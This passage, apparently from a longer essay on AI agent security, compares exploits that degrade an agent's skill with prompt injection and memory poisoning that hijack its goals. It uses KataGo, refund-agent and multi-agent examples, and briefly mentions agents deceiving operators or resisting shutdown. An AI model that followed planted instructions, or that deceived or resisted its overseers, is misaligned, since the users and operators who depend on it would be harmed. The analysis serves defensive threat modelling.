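The two attacks can require similar levels of access to the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if they know little or nothing, and gray-box if their knowledge is in between. KataGo's attackers had gray-box access, since they could run its network on any position but didn't use its weights. The attacker that forged permission from the user also had gray-box access, because it could see the assistant's standing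 instructions. Real attackers may need less access. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, reports that most attacks on language-model agents succeed with black-box access.

Exploits and persuasion require effort at different times. The ring attack took a lot of work to discover but takes almost none to reuse. A persuader needs little preparation, but may have to adapt each message to the user and try many of them. Both kinds of attacker can practise in private if the victim runs on a model that anyone can download or rent.

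Persuasion can also be hard to trace when its effect is delayed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by the time between planting the text and the harm. In one class, an agent saves the attacker's text to its memory in one session and acts on it in a later one. The first session then contains a normal write to memory and the later one a normal read, so an investigator has to compare the two to find the attack.

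Goals are not always harder to repair than skills. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved how well their agent pursued it. KataGo, by contrast, remained vulnerable to new ring attacks after nine rounds of training against such attacks. The coin agent faced an easier test, though, because nobody trained an opponent to search for levels that would still mislead it.

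### When a changed goal is worse

Langosco and colleagues make the main argument that changed goals are worse than degraded competence. They argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can do far more harm than an incompetent one does by accident, and that a very capable agent with such a goal might deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down.

Suppose two attackers target an assistant that can search a company's files and send email. One plants confusing figures, and the assistant gets a sales report wrong. The other convinces the assistant that its duties include collecting passwords for an audit. The assistant then searches every folder, recognises passwords in unfamiliar formats, and tries another method when one fails. The second attacker can now use the assistant's planning and persistence.

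But an attacker can make incompetence profitable. In a zero-sum game, the victim's blunder is exactly what its opponent wants. Score a win as +1 and a loss as −1. A KataGo that had somehow adopted the goal of losing could do no worse than −1 per game. With 4,096 visits, the real KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the ring attack and lost 97.3%, so its average score was

0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946

Reversing its goal would therefore have cost it at most another 0.054 per game.

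In trading, an exploit can cost a fund as much as persuasion would. Suppose a rival discovers a pattern of ordinary orders that gets a fund's agent to pay $103 for contracts worth $100. The rival sells it 1,000 contracts, gains $3,000, and can do so again the next day. The agent is still trying to make money for the fund, but the fund loses as much as it would if the rival had persuaded the agent to overpay for the same contracts.

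A failure of skill in a vehicle can kill people even if nobody profits. Vassilev and colleagues mention well-known cases in which altered images caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into lanes for oncoming traffic. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, so a brief error may be fatal. If somebody instead convinced the car's route planner that its passenger wanted to go to another town, the car would still stay in its lane and brake for pedestrians. Its intact skills would protect people from some of the consequences of its wrong goal. An attacker who could give the car the goal of hitting someone would be far more dangerous, but few route planners can accept such a goal.

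Persuasion may also achieve little if the agent has few permissions. Shahriar and colleagues rank agents by how much they may do without human approval, from those that only make recommendations to those that complete whole tasks alone. The ranking is based on authority, not ability, so the same model can run an agent at either end. If an assistant can only recommend payments, a scammer who convinces it still can't get it to make one.

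An agent that can only recommend a payment can still persuade the person who has the authority to make it. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks published in December 2025, includes cases in which agents' polished explanations misled people into approving harmful actions. Such an agent's effective permissions therefore include some of what its user would do on its advice.

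Given these cases, the argument that changed goals are the greater threat is strongest when an agent has broad permissions and enough time and ability to use them. Changing such an agent's goals gives an attacker a wide choice of outcomes, though the average loss may not be larger. The most extreme concerns, such as an agent resisting shutdown, apply less directly to a persuaded agent than to one that learned a wrong goal in training, because a fresh context removes the persuaded agent's new goal unless the agent has saved it.

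### The same success rate at different prices

The harm from repeated attacks depends on at least three quantities:

expected daily loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose a shop's refund agent receives 1,000 fraudulent requests a day, and 1% of them succeed. If the agent can pay at most $50 each time, the shop loses

1,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $500

An agent that pays $5,000 each time, and is exactly as hard to persuade, loses $50,000.

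The cap also changes who will bother to attack. The average request earns the attacker 50 cents in the first case and $50 in the second. At 50 cents, the attack pays only if software can write and send the requests very cheaply, whereas $50 could pay for a person's time. A higher cap may attract more and better attempts, so the loss could grow faster than the cap.

Now suppose someone finds a competence-degrading exploit. When a customer combines a discount with a partial return in a certain way, the agent calculates a refund $50 too high 97% of the time, even though it is still trying to pay the correct amount. With 1,000 such requests a day, the shop would lose $48,500 daily, nearly as much as it loses to persuasion when the agent can make far larger payments. Over 30 days, the exploit would cost about $1.46 million, compared with $15,000 for the unreliable persuasion of the capped agent.

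The shop would also have a harder time stopping the exploit by watching for failed attempts. Suppose it blocks an account after five refused requests. A persuader who succeeds 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a chance of

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of getting any money before the block. Someone using the exploit will almost certainly succeed on the first or second request. The persuader's 990 daily failures would warn the shop that an attack was under way, but the exploit would leave only about 30 failures among what look like ordinary returns.

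The exploit keeps working until somebody changes the model or the system around it. The shop could make a simple change, such as using ordinary software to calculate refunds, but KataGo's developer had no such substitute for the program's judgement of rings. The shop could also limit total refunds to $1,000 a day. This would contain the loss from either attack while the shop looked for the cause, but it would delay some genuine refunds.

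Neither kind of attack is always more reliable. Forged permission usually fooled Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant on the first attempt, while the ring attack rarely beat ELF OpenGo. A threat model should therefore use the success rate of the particular attack, along with the resources an attacker needs for each success. Studies often omit the second figure. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the field lacks universally comparable measures beyond the attack success rate.

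### What security taxonomies merge

Security teams often build threat models from published lists of risks, so they may miss an attack that a list omits. OWASP, a community organisation that publishes such lists for software developers, says it drew on more than 100 industry experts for its list of ten risks of AI agents (OWASP, 2025). The first is "agent goal hijack". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts got office assistants to send out data without anyone noticing.

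None of the ten risks is named for making an agent worse at its job. The closest is "cascading failures", where false signals spread through automated systems and do increasing damage. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed the entries in response to incidents, which may explain the gap. The owner of an agent that keeps losing money in negotiations may just conclude that it isn't very good, whereas an agent that leaks a file to a stranger has evidently been attacked.

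NIST's taxonomy puts the two attacks largely in one category. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that serves the attacker's objective. KataGo's defeat fits both parts, because in a zero-sum game the victim's bad play serves the attacker. The email assistant's submission of an employee's address fits both parts too.

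In Nagaraja and colleagues' kitchen scenario, the false report of a leaking fridge ruined the user's task but rarely achieved the attacker's aim. Careful analysts could classify that attack as either a failed integrity violation or what Vassilev and colleagues call an availability breakdown, an attack that disrupts people's access to a system's outputs or functions. Neither label would show whether the robot's goal had changed.

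A more recent survey, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), treats goal integrity as a separate security property. It reviews 66 studies and describes 32 families of threat, linking each to the security properties it violates. An agent has goal integrity if it pursues its authorised objective without an adversary redirecting it. The survey notes that an agent can reason consistently and still pursue an illegitimate objective.

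They have no matching property for skill. Consider an agent that buys used laptops by haggling with sellers, and a seller who has found a series of ordinary offers that always gets it to overpay. Here are the eight properties that Baek and colleagues use, applied to that sale:

| Property | What happens in the sale |
|---|---|
| Goal integrity | The agent is still trying to buy cheaply |
| State and knowledge integrity | Nobody has tampered with its memory or its data |
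| Action and authorisation integrity | It may pay this much |
| Interaction and trust integrity | It knows that it is dealing with a seller |
| Oversight and accountability | The log is complete |
| Confidentiality | No secrets leak |
| Availability | The agent keeps working |
| Physical safety | Nobody is in danger |

The owner has lost money to a deliberate attack that violates none of the eight properties. Baek and colleagues do list "reliability sabotage" under reasoning and planning subversion, a family they label with goal integrity and trust integrity. They warn that a family's labels need not apply to every example in it, so this isn't an error, but a reader who looked up sabotage would find no property that describes it.

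Chu's survey uses an even wider category, since its threat model counts any attack that alters the agent's behaviour as an attack on integrity. That covers both kinds of attack and many others. The survey also leaves out attacks on models that are not language models, which excludes most of the research on adversarial policies. That limit is sensible for a survey of language-model agents, but a team relying on the survey would not learn how well ordinary moves can beat a superhuman agent.

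Yet Chu gives a good reason to separate the two attacks. Chu criticises lists that sort threats by type because they put attacks that need different defences under the same label. For example, an older OWASP list for language-model applications had a category called insecure plugin design. Chu places two real incidents from that category in different parts of an agent system. In one, a malicious tool secretly copied emails, and the remedy is to verify tools before installing them. In the other, a project file got GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to run code, and the remedy is to isolate what tools return. By the same reasoning, "alters behaviour" is too broad a label if it covers both a bad estimate and a false instruction.

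### Spread between agents

Agents increasingly work in groups, where a persuaded agent can pass the attacker's message on to others even if it doesn't intend to recruit them. Qwen3-235B continued the drift it inherited from GPT-4o mini's trading record, even though nobody had argued with it directly. Baek and colleagues describe how text in a shared memory can influence agents that never encountered the attacker.

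Whether a message dies out or spreads depends on two numbers in the simplest model. If each persuaded agent passes the message to k others, and each of those accepts it with probability p, the expected number of newly persuaded agents after n rounds is

(k × p)ⁿ

If each persuaded agent writes to k = 5 others and persuades each with probability p = 0.3, each round is 1.5 times the size of the last, and the fifth round persuades about 7.6 new agents. If p falls to 0.15, each round is only 0.75 times the size of the last, and the message tends to disappear. Halving the success rate would therefore reduce the harm in a group by much more than half. Reducing the number of agents each one can write to would have a similar effect. Real groups won't match this calculation exactly, because agents overlap in whom they contact and may rephrase a message until it stops working.

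All copies of an agent share its weaknesses in skill, so these weaknesses do not need to spread from one copy to another. If a thousand copies of KataGo run on a thousand computers, all of them already misjudge rings of stones. An attacker still has to play each copy, because defeating one does not affect the others.

Shared weaknesses also undermine a common safeguard, which is to have several agents vote. If three agents each make a particular error 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least two are wrong is

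3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If three copies of the same model vote and an attacker has found an input that the model nearly always gets wrong, all three will nearly always be wrong together. Baek and colleagues warn that such correlated failures can create a false appearance of consensus. Persuasion raises the same problem, since a story that convinces one copy will often convince the others. A vote among different models would help more, if the attack doesn't transfer between them.

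Errors can also spread when one agent relies on another's work. If the laptop buyer reports its inflated prices to an agent that sets next month's budget, the budget will be too high even though the second agent reasons correctly. These errors stay within the original task, whereas an agent persuaded to take on a new task can pass that task to other agents.

The best way to connect agents may depend on which harm matters most. Baek and colleagues compare two earlier studies. The first tested AiTM, an attack on the messages between agents, and chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, were particularly vulnerable. The second, MAMA, measured how much private data a group of agents leaked, and chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked least. These results don't conflict, because the attackers had different powers and the studies measured different things, but they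 don't support a single ranking of arrangements by safety.

Evidence on groups of agents is still limited. Of the 22 experimental studies that Baek and colleagues examined in detail, 16 tested single agents. They chose only studies with public code, data or similar materials, so the wider literature may focus less on single agents. Shahriar and colleagues report that tests rarely cover communication between agents, and that "prompt infection", in which injected text spreads from agent to agent, is among the threats with the fewest defences.

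### Whether limits make the distinction unnecessary

A practical developer might say that the difference hardly matters, because a $50 limit on the refund agent's payments protects the shop whether the agent was persuaded, deceived or bad at arithmetic. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP recommends "least agency", which means giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Developers can apply that advice without working out an agent's operative goal. For a team with little time, it is probably the best place to start.

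Limits work less well when the harm comes from actions the agent exists to perform. Every move that lost KataGo a game was legal, and forbidding those moves would have required judging the position better than KataGo did. Similarly, a car must be allowed to steer, even though steering the wrong way can cause a crash. The owner of the laptop-buying agent can cap the price at $500, but if the laptops are worth $300, the agent can still overpay by $200 each time. Persuasion can also cause harm within limits. In one case, planted text changed a payment from 50 to 51, although the user could check that amount against the bill.

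A developer also needs the distinction to decide when to relax a limit. Suppose a new model makes far fewer mistakes in calculating refunds, and the shop raises its cap from $50 to $500. The shop has good evidence about the model's arithmetic but none about whether false stories can persuade it. If persuasion still succeeds 1% of the time, the expected loss from 1,000 attempts a day rises from $500 to $5,000. The shop should also have tested the new model against dishonest customers before raising the cap.

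Chu divides an agent system into layers, such as the model, its memory and its tools, and argues formally for using several kinds of defence. A defence that examines only one layer doesn't improve the chance of stopping an attack that leaves no trace in that layer. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. It doesn't refute the practical developer, because a payment caused by a false memory still goes through the payment tool, where a cap will limit it. The argument has more force against detectors, since a filter that looks for commands in emails wouldn't flag a seller's ordinary offers.

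The distinction also matters for recovery after an attack, even if a limit kept the loss small. If a false story persuaded a refund agent, deleting the story and any notes the agent made from it should return the agent to its assigned goal. Deleting the record of the attack would not fix an agent that miscalculates certain returns, and it would overpay the next customer who knew the trick.
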